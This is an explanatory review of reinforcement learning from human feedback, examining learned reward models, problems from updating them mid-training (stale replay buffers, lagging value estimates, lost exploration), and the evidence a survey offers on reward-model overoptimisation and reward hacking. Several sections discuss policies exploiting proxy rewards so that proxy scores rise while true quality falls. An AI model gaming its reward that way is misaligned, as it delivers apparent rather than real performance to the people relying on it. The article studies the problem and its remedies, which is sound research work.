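# Changing Reward Signals and Overoptimisation in Reinforcement Learning from Learned Reward Models

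## How does an agent learn from a learned reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a computer program on tasks whose goals are hard to write as a formula. People judge which samples of the program's behaviour they prefer. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict those judgements, and the program learns to earn high scores from it. Researchers have applied RLHF to simulated robots, video games and image generation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) credits it with a decisive role in directing large language models toward human objectives. However, the reward model's score is an estimate, and in many set-ups developers keep revising the model while the program is still learning from it.

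### Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, at each step of interaction with an environment, an agent observes the current state, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state. For a simulated walking robot, the state might be the joint angles and velocities, the action might be a set of torques, and the reward might be the distance covered in that step. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, written $\pi$. In current systems, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each available action. A sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, written $\tau$.

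Training aims at a high total over the whole trajectory, which means that a poor step now can be worth taking for a better one later. The usual total is the discounted return,

$$R(\tau) = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a trajectory with rewards 0, 0 and 1 has a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

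Most algorithms also estimate a value function, $V_\pi(s)$, which is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows policy $\pi$ from there on. A related function, $Q_\pi(s,a)$, gives the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The difference $Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$ is the advantage of the action. If a state has value 5 and turning left leads to an expected return of 6, turning left has an advantage of +1, and a learning algorithm should make it more likely. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, explains that the value of a starting point is the reward expected there plus the value of wherever the agent lands next. In symbols, $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the average of $r + \gamma Q_\pi(s',a')$ over the possible next states $s'$ and next actions $a'$. Algorithms use this relationship to correct one estimate using another.

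The standard formal model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor and a reward function $R(s,a)$. The reward function does not change during training, so the same action in the same state always earns the same reward on average. Earlier experience therefore remains good evidence about current rewards.

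### Why learn the reward at all?

Hand-written reward functions often fail. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ask how one would reward a robot for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple function that roughly fits the task may reward behaviour that satisfies nobody. Kaufmann and colleagues collect cases from earlier work, including agents that quit a game early because staying in it reduced their reward.

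Demonstrations help with some tasks, but few people could demonstrate how to move a many-jointed robot whose body is nothing like theirs. Having a person reward the agent directly is far too slow, since the agents that Christiano and colleagues had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a reward model, people judge a small sample of the behaviour and the network extrapolates to the rest. In the researchers' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Using 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the researchers trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright each time, a behaviour for which they had no obvious reward formula.

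They asked people to compare two clips rather than score each one because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing. However, each comparison provides little information.

### From comparisons to a reward

The link between comparisons and rewards is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Take two clips of behaviour, A and B, and add up the rewards that the network assigns to the steps of each, giving $R_A$ and $R_B$. The model's probability that a person prefers A is

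$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}.$$

If the totals are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 0 or 1 as the gap between them widens. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until these probabilities match people's answers as well as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison it is

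$$-\mu_A \ln \hat P(A \succ B) - \mu_B \ln \hat P(B \succ A),$$

where $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_B = 0$ if the person chose A, the reverse if the person chose B, and both are 0.5 if the person called it a tie. The total loss is the sum over all comparisons in the database.

Suppose clips A and B each have three steps. The network gives A the rewards 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, which sum to 2.0, and gives B 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, which sum to 1.0. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a person prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.731. The loss is $-\ln 0.731 \approx 0.313$ if the person chooses A and $-\ln 0.269 \approx 1.313$ if the person chooses B. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap has size 0.269 for A and 0.731 for B, so the less likely answer pushes the network's scores about 2.7 times as hard. If later fitting widens the gap to 2 in favour of A, the predicted probability rises to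 0.881, and the loss on an answer of "A" falls to 0.127.

Now add 10 to the reward of every step. The totals become 32 and 31, the gap is still 1 and the prediction is still 0.731. In general, adding a constant $c$ to every reward multiplies both exponentials by the same factor when the clips have $k$ steps each:

$$\frac{e^{R_A + kc}}{e^{R_A + kc} + e^{R_B + kc}} = \frac{e^{kc}\,e^{R_A}}{e^{kc}\left(e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}\right)} = \hat P(A \succ B).$$

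The constant cancels only when the clips are of equal length. If A had one more step than B, the constant would shift the gap by $c$. By contrast, doubling every reward in the example would double the gap and move the prediction to 0.881. Comparisons between clips of equal length therefore give information about differences in reward but not about its overall level, so two fits of the same network can agree on every comparison and still assign quite different rewards. Christiano and colleagues addressed this by rescaling the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before passing them to the agent.

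They adjusted the formula to assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people keep making mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This lowers the example's prediction from 0.731 to $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.05 \approx 0.708$ and caps every prediction at 0.95. They also trained a small ensemble, usually of three networks on different resamplings of the data, and averaged the normalised outputs.

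For a language model, the comparison is usually between two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each complete response a single score. The formula is the same, with these scores in place of the totals. Because each response has only one score, the constant cancels even if the responses differ in length.

### The training loop and its schedules

The full procedure is a cycle. The policy produces trajectories, people compare pairs of clips from these trajectories, and supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The policy then trains on scores from the new reward model, which changes its behaviour and therefore the clips people compare next.

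In the robot and Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, these processes ran side by side, so the agent never had to wait for a person. The clips lasted one to two seconds and contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair, so each task required between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human effort in total. The team drew many candidate pairs and sent people those on which the ensemble members disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation to picking the most informative pairs, and on some tasks it did worse than picking at random. The first comparisons came from an untrained policy. The team then reduced the rate of new comparisons in inverse proportion to elapsed training time, as a compromise between having a good reward model early and correcting it when the agent reached unfamiliar states.

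Developers choose how often to update the reward model. Under continuous updating, as in those experiments, new comparisons keep arriving and the scores shift throughout training. Developers can also update in rounds, which is often called iterated RLHF. In each round, they freeze the reward model, train a policy on it, collect judgements on the new policy's outputs and retrain the reward model. The scores therefore stay constant within a round and jump between rounds. The cheapest option is to fit the reward model once and keep it frozen throughout policy training. The agent then faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed reward, but that reward reflects only the behaviour that people saw before training began. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a fully offline variant in which both the comparisons and the policy's training data come from stored data.

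### How the policy uses the scores

Almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can train a policy with a learned reward model. The most important difference here is which experience the algorithm learns from. An on-policy algorithm uses only trajectories that the current policy has just produced, and discards them after the update. An off-policy algorithm also learns from the experience of earlier policies, which it keeps in a replay buffer. A typical buffer entry holds a state, an action, the reward received and the next state, and the algorithm draws a random batch of entries for each update. On-policy training is usually more stable, but off-policy training needs less new interaction because it uses each piece of experience many times. When the reward is learned, the reward in an old entry came from the model in use when the agent collected it, and that model may have changed since.

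The on-policy algorithm most closely associated with language models is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It collects a batch of behaviour, scores it, and estimates the advantage $A$ of each action with the help of a second network, the critic, which learns the value function. It then makes actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely, but only by small amounts at a time. Let $\rho$ be the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. PPO maximises the average of

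$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where "clip" confines $\rho$ to a narrow band around 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an action that had probability 0.10 and turned out well gains nothing further in this objective once its probability passes 0.12. Any further rise has to wait for the next batch.

PPO limits the size of each step, but many small steps can still carry a policy a long way. Training of language models therefore commonly adds a second restraint, tied to a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the objective is

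$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected score from the reward model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of $\ln\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, in units called nats. A response that the reference model gives with probability 0.02 and the trained policy with probability 0.16 contributes $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ to that average. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of each nat. This form treats the whole response as one action with one reward, which Kaufmann and colleagues relate to the simpler family of bandit problems; one can equally treat each word fragment as an action, with the reward arriving at the end.

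For a fixed reward, the best policy has a closed form, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, with scores of 1 and 0. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, at a divergence of 0.11 nats from the reference model. At $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 88% of the time, at 0.33 nats, and at $\beta = 0.1$ practically always, at 0.69 nats. A small $\beta$ therefore makes the policy strongly favour the higher-scoring response, even when the reward model has the scores the wrong way round and that response is the worse one.

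### Proxy, true and gold reward

The reward model's score is a proxy reward, meant to approximate the true reward. The true reward is roughly how people would rate each behaviour if they could judge every one carefully. Developers train on the proxy because they cannot compute the true reward, which also makes it hard to measure how far apart the two are.

Researchers get round this by using tasks with a known score. Christiano and colleagues took simulated robot tasks and Atari games, hid the score from the agent and had an automatic judge use it to answer comparisons. They could then plot the agent's real score against training time. On the robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the agent to do nearly as well as one trained on the score itself. Even a known score can differ from what people want, though. On one task, with a four-legged robot, the agent did better with human judges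 than with the automatic one, apparently because the humans had been told to favour a robot that stood upright.

Language tasks have no built-in score, so experimenters supply one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses a gold reward model, a larger network whose scores replace human judgement. Proxy reward models of various sizes learn from the gold model's labels, policies train on the proxies, and the gold model scores the results. In one series, the experimenters held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 examples and varied only the size of the proxy. This design makes "true" reward easy to measure in any quantity. However, the results describe a gap between two neural networks, and the gold model may share blind spots with the proxy that human judges would not have.

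Each refit of the reward model changes the scores that the policy is learning to raise. This makes the reward non-stationary, whereas reinforcement learning algorithms assume a fixed reward function. Every version of the model is also only an approximate proxy for the true reward, so optimising hard against it can lead to overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the regime where further gains in proxy reward strictly lower the true reward.

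## What do Kaufmann et al. (2024) claim, and on what evidence?

Kaufmann and colleagues discuss changing rewards and overoptimisation in a few paragraphs of a long survey. They first posted it in December 2023, revised it in April 2024 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in July 2025. The published version mostly covers control and robotics, with a separate section on language models. It contains no new experiments on either problem, so the evidence for each claim comes from the studies it cites.

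### Claims about a changing reward

The first claim, that updating the reward model violates the fixed-reward assumption, follows from definitions and needs no experiment, but it applies only when a policy continues training after an update. It also doesn't show how harmful the violation is, because both a refit that changes every score by 1% and one that reverses the ranking of two behaviours violate the assumption.

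Kaufmann et al. then observe that conventional algorithms have worked anyway, "with little to no modification". They divide these algorithms into two families. Policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, directly raise the probability of actions that turned out well. Value-based methods learn the function $Q$ and favour the actions with the highest estimates, usually drawing on a replay buffer. Christiano et al. had argued that policy-gradient methods suit a changing reward better. Later researchers nevertheless got value-based methods to work, in some cases by recomputing the rewards in the replay buffer whenever the reward model changes. For this technique, called relabelling, the survey cites Ibarz et al. (2018) and Lee et al. (2021), whose algorithm is called PEBBLE.

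Most of the evidence that ordinary algorithms can handle a changing reward comes from training runs that ended well. Such a run shows that the agent could tolerate the changes on that task, but not how much they harmed its learning. The closest thing to a measurement of that harm is the robot comparison by Christiano and colleagues, in which agents trained on a learned reward did nearly as well as agents trained on the hidden score, which never changes. The small gap between them reflects both the errors in the reward model and the disruption from updating it, which suggests that neither did much lasting damage on those tasks. However, Kaufmann and colleagues note elsewhere that a learned reward can spread credit over the steps of a trajectory in a helpful way, and this advantage could hide some of the harm.

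For language models, they cite Ouyang and colleagues (2022), who used PPO to train InstructGPT, a model that follows written instructions. This is weaker support because the reward model stayed fixed while PPO ran, so the success of that training is little evidence of how PPO behaves when the scores change during training.

There is even less evidence for the preference for policy-gradient methods. Christiano and colleagues justify it in about a sentence, saying that they chose policy gradients because the learned reward may change and they want algorithms that are robust to change. They used one policy-gradient algorithm for the robots and another for Atari, and didn't compare either with a value-based method. The survey accurately says that they "argue" for the preference, but it is not an experimental finding.

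The survey also mentions Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization (Wu and colleagues, 2023). Unlike PPO, it is provably unaffected when one reward function is replaced with an equivalent one. Kaufmann and colleagues do not present it as a solution to changing rewards, but it seems relevant. Refitted reward models can differ in the overall level of their scores, and an algorithm that ignores this level would be unaffected by that part of the change.

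### Claims about an inaccurate reward

The second group of claims concerns the danger of overoptimisation, for which Kaufmann and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao and colleagues, and a formal treatment of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues (2022). They also cite a warning by McKinney and colleagues (2022) about evaluating reward models: a reward model trained alongside one policy may fail when used to train a completely new policy.

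They list several remedies. Developers can update the reward model during training, using more comparisons of the current policy's behaviour. They can build a better reward model, for example by combining several networks, as Coste and colleagues (2024) did, or putting extra weight on difficult examples, as Zheng and colleagues (2024) did. They can also constrain the policy, either by keeping it close to human demonstrations or by pursuing reward only up to a threshold, an approach Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated.

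For several of these points, the survey relies on *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues at DeepMind. The table lists the main claims and what supports them.

| Claim | Source cited | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the reward model violates the fixed-reward assumption | None | Argument from definitions |
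| Ordinary algorithms work with little change | Christiano and colleagues; Ouyang and colleagues | Simulation; language-model training with a fixed reward model |
| Policy-gradient methods suit a changing reward better | Christiano and colleagues | Argument, untested |
| Value-based methods work with relabelling | Ibarz and colleagues; Lee and colleagues | Simulation, with an ablation of relabelling by Lee and colleagues |
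| Training on an approximate reward can overoptimise it | Gao and colleagues; Skalse and colleagues | Simulation; mathematical argument |
| Updating the reward model during training helps | Christiano and colleagues; Gao and colleagues; Abramson and colleagues | Ablation; simulation with frozen reward models; two rounds on one simulated task |
| A reward model may fail with a new policy | McKinney and colleagues | Simulation |
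| Better reward models reduce the problem | Coste and colleagues; Zheng and colleagues | Language-model experiments |
| Constraints on the policy reduce the problem | Ouyang and colleagues; Abramson and colleagues; Moskovitz and colleagues | Established practice; a brief remark on one set-up; language-model experiments |

Christiano and colleagues tested online updating with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what difference it makes. They collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout it, and the resulting agents did poorly.

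Kaufmann and colleagues say that later work confirmed this finding, citing Gao and colleagues as an example. But Gao and colleagues trained every policy on a frozen reward model, and considered repeated updating only in a calculation based on their fitted curves. Their experiments show that hard optimisation against a frozen reward model can lower the gold score. The conclusion that updating would have prevented the decline depends on an assumption they did not test, that fresh comparisons would correct the errors the policy had found. This assumption is plausible, and the ablation by Christiano and colleagues supports it for robots and Atari games.

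Updating the reward model to limit overoptimisation also changes the reward signal during policy training, which is the first problem again. Kaufmann et al. recommend updating with "sufficient frequency" in their discussion of reward learning, and discuss the changing reward separately, under policy learning. They do not say how a developer should choose the frequency when both problems matter.

### The playhouse experiments

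Abramson and colleagues worked in a simulated 3D house full of furniture and toys. In each five-minute episode, a setter gave instructions or asked questions, and a solver carried them out or answered. The team first trained an agent to imitate human solvers. People then played as setters with this agent as the solver, and raters watched recordings and marked the moments when the solver made progress or went wrong. The team collected about 5.1 million marks on 365,000 episodes, which included games between humans. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), a post about the project, explains that without this imitation training, agents moved at random and talked nonsense, which left people with almost nothing to judge.

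Comparing two whole episodes would have been hard, since the rooms, tasks and conversations differed. The team instead compared moments within the same episode. The reward model assigns a utility $U_t$ to everything that has happened up to time $t$. If there are only positive marks between times $t_1$ and $t_2$, the later moment counts as the preferred one, and training raises

$$\hat P(t_2 \succ t_1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U_{t_2}-U_{t_1})}}.$$

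If there are only negative marks, the preference runs the other way. The model skips pairs with mixed marks between them, and training pushes the utilities of two moments together when there are no marks between them. The reward for each step is then the change in utility,

$$r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t.$$

Suppose a setter asks for an orange duck, and the utility is 0.5 before the solver picks it up and 2.0 afterwards. The model gives a probability of $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82, that the later moment is better, and the solver earns a total reward of 1.5 over the interval. Adding 10 to every utility would change neither figure, so this design removes one source of arbitrary variation between refits, the overall level of the utilities.

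The agent started from the imitation agent's weights and trained with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the simulator replayed a setter's recorded behaviour while the agent acted freely. The setter could not react to the agent, so the agent could not practise a real exchange, such as asking a question and using the answer.

Imitation learning levelled off after about 700,000 updates on a test of putting one object next to another, and adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. In live sessions, people judged 89% of the new agent's interactions successful, about 93% of the rate for human solvers. The reward model's score rose throughout training, both on the training episodes and on held-out ones. Abramson and colleagues do not report human judgements worsening while that score kept rising, which would indicate overoptimisation.

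They also tried a different reward model, which predicted whether a rater would leave a positive mark, a negative mark or none at each moment, and used marks sampled from these predictions directly as rewards. The resulting agent beat the imitation agent but did significantly worse than the one trained on changes in utility. So how developers turn judgements into rewards can matter a good deal, even before they update the model.

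The experiment on updating used a single task, building a tower. In the first round, people asked the imitation agent to build towers in 55,000 episodes, and raters marked the recordings. The team trained a reward model on these marks, then used it to train an agent. In the second round, people made similar requests to the first-round agent in another 66,000 episodes. The team added the new marks to the old ones, retrained the reward model and trained a second agent. DeepMind reports that the imitation agent succeeded 28% of the time, the first-round agent 57% and the second-round agent 72%, compared with 61% for human players.

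Kaufmann and colleagues fairly describe this as a comparison between a reward model trained offline and iterative improvement, in which iteration did better. But the second reward model had learned from 121,000 episodes and the first from only 55,000. No comparison agent had a reward model trained on 121,000 episodes of the imitation agent's behaviour, so the 15-point gain could come from more data, from data on a better agent, or from both. There is also no sign that the first agent had overoptimised its reward model, since it had doubled the imitation agent's success rate. The second round improved an agent that was already getting better, rather than reversing a decline.

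The tower experiment also doesn't test learning from a changing reward. In both rounds the team restarted the agent from the imitation agent's weights and trained it on that round's reward model, so neither agent had to adjust to an update. Restarting avoids the first problem but requires repeating the reinforcement learning in each round. Abramson and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and leave open how best to interleave training with human interaction. They mention preliminary experiments on a question-answering task about naming objects but report no results for it.

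The survey uses another experiment by Abramson and colleagues as an example of overoptimising an imperfect reward model, but it fits poorly. The agent had no learned reward model. It trained on six kinds of task with computer-generated instructions, such as lifting or counting objects, and hand-written code checked whether it had succeeded. It did well on those tasks but poorly on 162 harder scenarios drawn from sessions with people. The researchers suggest that it could not generalise to the variety of things people ask for. The result resembles overoptimisation in that the scripted reward was a poor proxy for being useful to people. However, the experiment cannot show whether the agent did poorly because the reward was faulty or because the range of training tasks was too narrow.

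Kaufmann et al. give a better argument for updating in their discussion of related work. They describe human-derived annotation as local, meaning that raters judge only the behaviour they see, so the reward model gives useful scores only near the current policy and developers must collect more judgements as the policy changes. They do not test this argument, but it explains why more data from an old policy might be a poor substitute for data from the new one.

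Finally, the survey cites the playhouse work by Abramson and colleagues, who penalised KL divergence from the imitation agent and found that they needed the penalty only for the part of the policy that decided when to speak. Kaufmann and colleagues take this to mean that such regularisation matters in some cases and not in others. The finding is narrower, because the agent continued to imitate human players throughout reinforcement learning. The imitation objective had a weight of 1 for movement and 5 for language, while the corresponding reinforcement learning objectives had weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Movement did not need the KL penalty when imitation was already constraining the policy, but the team did not report what happened with neither constraint.

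## What happens to the learning algorithm when its reward model is updated?

When developers replace the reward model partway through training, the policy, the value estimates and any stored experience still reflect the old one. Learning can suffer because the replay buffer contains old rewards, the value estimates lag behind the new scores, the policy no longer tries alternatives, or the overall level and spread of the scores have changed. Each problem has its own remedy, and an algorithm that is immune to one can still be badly affected by another.

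### Old rewards in the replay buffer

Take a choice between two actions, A and B, each of which ends the episode. The old reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.6. The new one scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.6, so B is now the better action. Suppose the learner estimates the value of each action by averaging the rewards in its buffer, and a fraction $f$ of its records of A date from before the update. Its estimate for A is

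$$f \times 1.0 + (1-f) \times 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.8f,$$

which stays above 0.6 until $f$ falls below one half. If the buffer held 1,000 records of A at the time of the update, 250 more tries bring the average down only to 0.84. The learner has to take the worse action 1,000 more times before its estimates even draw level. A buffer of limited size shortens the delay by discarding its oldest entries, but buffers often hold a million steps.

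Deep off-policy algorithms have the same weakness, though it is less obvious. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common choice for simulated robots, trains a network to make $Q(s,a)$ match $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $r$ is the reward stored in the replay buffer. If the buffer holds two different rewards for the same step, the least-squares fit is their average. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) points out that this reuse of old experience makes SAC fragile when the reward changes.

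PEBBLE addresses this by relabelling the whole buffer every time the reward model is updated. In the example, the rewards in all 1,000 records of A drop to 0.2 at once, and the ranking flips without any new trials. The full algorithm runs as follows.

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without any reward model. Its reward is a measure of novelty, the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the states in the buffer.
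2. The algorithm picks pairs of clips from the buffer and asks a judge which clip in each pair is better.
3. It refits an ensemble of three reward networks to all the comparisons so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. It overwrites the reward in every buffer entry with the new model's output.
5. The agent goes back to acting. It stores each new step with the current model's reward, and SAC updates the policy and the $Q$-function on random batches from the whole buffer. On the walking and running tasks, the algorithm returns to the judge every 20,000 steps, or roughly every 20 episodes.

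When the first comparisons arrive, every reward in the buffer measures novelty and is unrelated to the task. The first relabelling overwrites these rewards, so the algorithm can learn the task from data collected during exploration. An on-policy algorithm would have had to discard that data.

Lee and colleagues tested relabelling with an ablation on a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk, running each variant ten times. An automatic judge with access to the true reward answered 1,400 comparisons in 20 feedback sessions of 70. Relabelling alone improved performance significantly, and adding the exploration phase raised both the speed of learning and the final level. They describe the gains as large and show them as learning curves, but give no figure for the final scores.

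The ablation by Lee and colleagues is good evidence that outdated rewards hurt SAC on the one task it covers. It compared an agent that corrected the old rewards in its buffer with one that kept them. It did not include an agent that emptied its buffer at every update, which would also have avoided outdated rewards but lost its experience. The ablation therefore doesn't show how much the agent gained from keeping old experience and correcting it, rather than starting a new buffer.

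Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had already achieved the same effect in another way in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their agent builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a value-based method. Each entry in its buffer holds an observation, an action, a discount factor and the next observation, but no reward. The current reward model computes the rewards each time the agent draws a batch for learning, so there are no outdated rewards to correct.

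Calculating rewards when entries are drawn from the buffer takes about as much computation as relabelling the whole buffer after each update. Their training ran in 500 iterations of 100,000 steps, and the reward model stayed fixed within each iteration. The agent drew 32 entries every 4 steps, so each iteration required at least 800,000 reward calculations. Relabelling a full buffer once would have required a million.

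One quantity does go stale in this design, the priority of each entry in the buffer. The agent draws an entry more often if its value estimate was badly wrong the last time it drew that entry, and it recalculates the priority only when it draws the entry again. An entry whose reward changed a lot in an update can therefore keep a low priority. The agent will eventually correct its estimate, but it doesn't start with the entries that most need correcting.

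Relabelling is still used in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), where a DQN agent learns from the preferences of a large language model instead of a person. The agent fills its first buffer while training on an arbitrary stand-in reward, then relabels every stored step whenever the reward model changes.

### Value estimates that lag behind

Correct rewards in the buffer do not make the value estimates correct, because the network that stores those estimates learned them from the old reward. How far out can they be? If an update changes every reward by at most $e$, then for a fixed policy the discounted total changes by at most

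$$e + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \dots = \frac{e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.05$, the bound $e/(1-\gamma)$ on the change in value is 5, a hundred times the change in any single reward. These numbers are realistic, since Ibarz and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and scaled their learned rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05. *RIME* (2024), a paper on learning from unreliable preferences, proves the same inequality for the average gap between values under a learned reward and values under the true one.

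The value estimates take a long time to reach their new values because the learner updates each one using another estimate. Suppose a state always leads back to itself with a reward of 0.50, so that its value is 50 with a discount factor of 0.99. An update to the reward model raises the reward to 0.55 and the true value to 55. The learner's next target is $0.55 + 0.99 \times 50 = 50.05$, so one round of learning closes 1% of the gap. It takes 69 rounds to close half the gap and 459 to come within 0.05 of the true value.

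DQN agents are slower still, because they compute targets from a separate copy of the network that they refresh only occasionally. Ibarz and colleagues refreshed theirs every 8,000 steps and changed the reward model every 100,000, which leaves about 12 refreshes between updates. In the example, 12 refreshes would close about 11% of the gap with targets that look one step ahead, and about 30% with targets that look three steps ahead. The agent used a mixture of the two, so most of the gap would have remained when the reward model changed again.

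Nevertheless, this agent learned to play several games well. One likely reason is that the bound describes the worst case, in which all the rewards move in the same direction. In a game that never ends, such a change adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it doesn't affect which action the agent chooses. Changes that favour one action over another often appear in the immediate reward, which enters the target directly. A change is damaging when it affects the reward for something many steps away. With three-step targets and 12 refreshes, it can affect targets at most 36 steps earlier before the next update, or about 2.4 seconds of play. Generalisation by the network may help the agent react sooner, but it doesn't make the targets change any faster.

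On-policy algorithms have a version of the same problem in the critic. If every reward rises by 0.05 and PPO's critic has not yet adjusted, every step looks 0.05 better than expected. PPO usually sums these errors over later steps, weighting the one $k$ steps ahead by $(\gamma\lambda)^k$. Lee and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.92$ in their PPO experiments on the walking and running tasks. With these values, the errors sum to $0.05/(1 - 0.99 \times 0.92)$, or about 0.56, so PPO overestimates every action's advantage by that amount and reinforces whatever the agent did. Many implementations subtract the average advantage of the batch, which removes an error that all actions share.

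However, the same sum helps the critic recover. If the critic trains on these longer targets, one full round closes 0.56 of the gap of 5, or 11%, compared with 1% for one-step targets. The longer targets include many steps of new rewards, so they depend less on the critic's old estimates. This gives some theoretical support to the idea that on-policy methods adapt faster, although the advantage comes from the longer targets, which off-policy methods can also use.

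The obvious remedy is to let the value estimates settle before the policy moves on, either by training them for longer after each update or by updating the reward model less often. *Dual-Force* (2025) describes a more ambitious remedy for agents that learn varied behaviours from stored data. In this setting the reward changes at every iteration, often with a single gradient step in between, and the researchers warn that training on such a changing reward can make the whole procedure collapse. They give the value function and the policy a compressed description of the current reward, produced by an encoder trained beforehand on random reward functions. When the reward changes, the value function receives a new input and does not have to unlearn its old outputs. The method is appealing for RLHF, but the rewards in *Dual-Force* do not come from human judgements, and the encoder would have to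 cope with whatever reward functions a refit produces.

Meta-Reward-Net (Liu et al., 2022) addresses a related weakness. A $Q$-function normally learns about the task only through the reward model, so it absorbs that model's errors and its estimates can become overconfident. Meta-Reward-Net trains both the $Q$-function and the reward model to predict people's comparisons accurately, so the value estimates also depend directly on the human data. A changed reward still takes time to pass back through many steps.

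### A policy that has stopped exploring

A policy usually becomes less random as it trains. This does little harm if the reward is fixed and the policy has found good actions. But if the reward later changes, the policy may rarely try the actions that have become better.

Christiano and colleagues trained their simulated robots with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. TRPO relies on this limit to keep the agent exploring, because a policy that narrows slowly enough will have tried most of the alternatives by the time it settles. Christiano and colleagues observed that this can leave too little exploration when the reward keeps changing, so they adjusted the entropy bonus, an extra reward for randomness. The policy's entropy, $-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$, is highest when all actions are equally likely. The entropy bonus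 was the only setting they changed from values that work well on ordinary tasks.

In the two-action example, the policy adapts to the new reward model much more slowly if it has already settled on A. Let $p$ be the probability that the policy chooses B. Under the new model, the expected reward is $0.2 + 0.4p$, and a policy-gradient update increases the log-odds of B in proportion to $0.4\,p(1-p)$. This value is 0.1 at $p = 0.5$. If the policy has settled on A and $p$ has fallen to 0.001, the value is about 0.0004, which is 250 times smaller, and the agent tries B only once in 1,000 attempts on average.

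With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1, the best policy under the old model would still choose B with probability $1/(1+e^{4})$, or 1.8% of the time. When the new model arrives, the push from the reward is about 18 times as strong as when B has probability 0.001. Before the update, the policy loses an average of about 0.007 in reward per choice. This loss seems worthwhile if the reward is likely to change and pointless if it isn't, which may be why settings tuned for fixed rewards do not carry over to changing ones.

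Other algorithms keep some randomness by design. SAC includes entropy in its objective. The agent of Ibarz and colleagues took random actions 10% of the time at first, then 1% of the time from step 100,000 to the end of its 50-million-step run. At the 1% rate, with 18 actions available, it picked any particular one at random about once in 1,800 steps. A KL penalty does something similar for language models by keeping some probability on responses that the reference model would give.

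Off-policy learners can also recover without exploring. If the buffer still holds records of B, relabelling them lets the learner update its estimate of B's value without trying B again. Relabelling therefore protects against lost exploration as well as outdated rewards, but only for actions that the agent has tried and the buffer still records.

### Shifts in level and spread

Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so a refit can shift every score up or down even if people's preferences haven't changed. The spread of the scores is also less stable than the formula implies. If a judge is perfectly consistent, widening the gaps between scores always improves the fit, so the final spread depends on how long the network trained and how strongly its developers regularised it. Ibarz and colleagues, who used an automatic judge that made no mistakes in most of their experiments,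 treated the scale as arbitrary.

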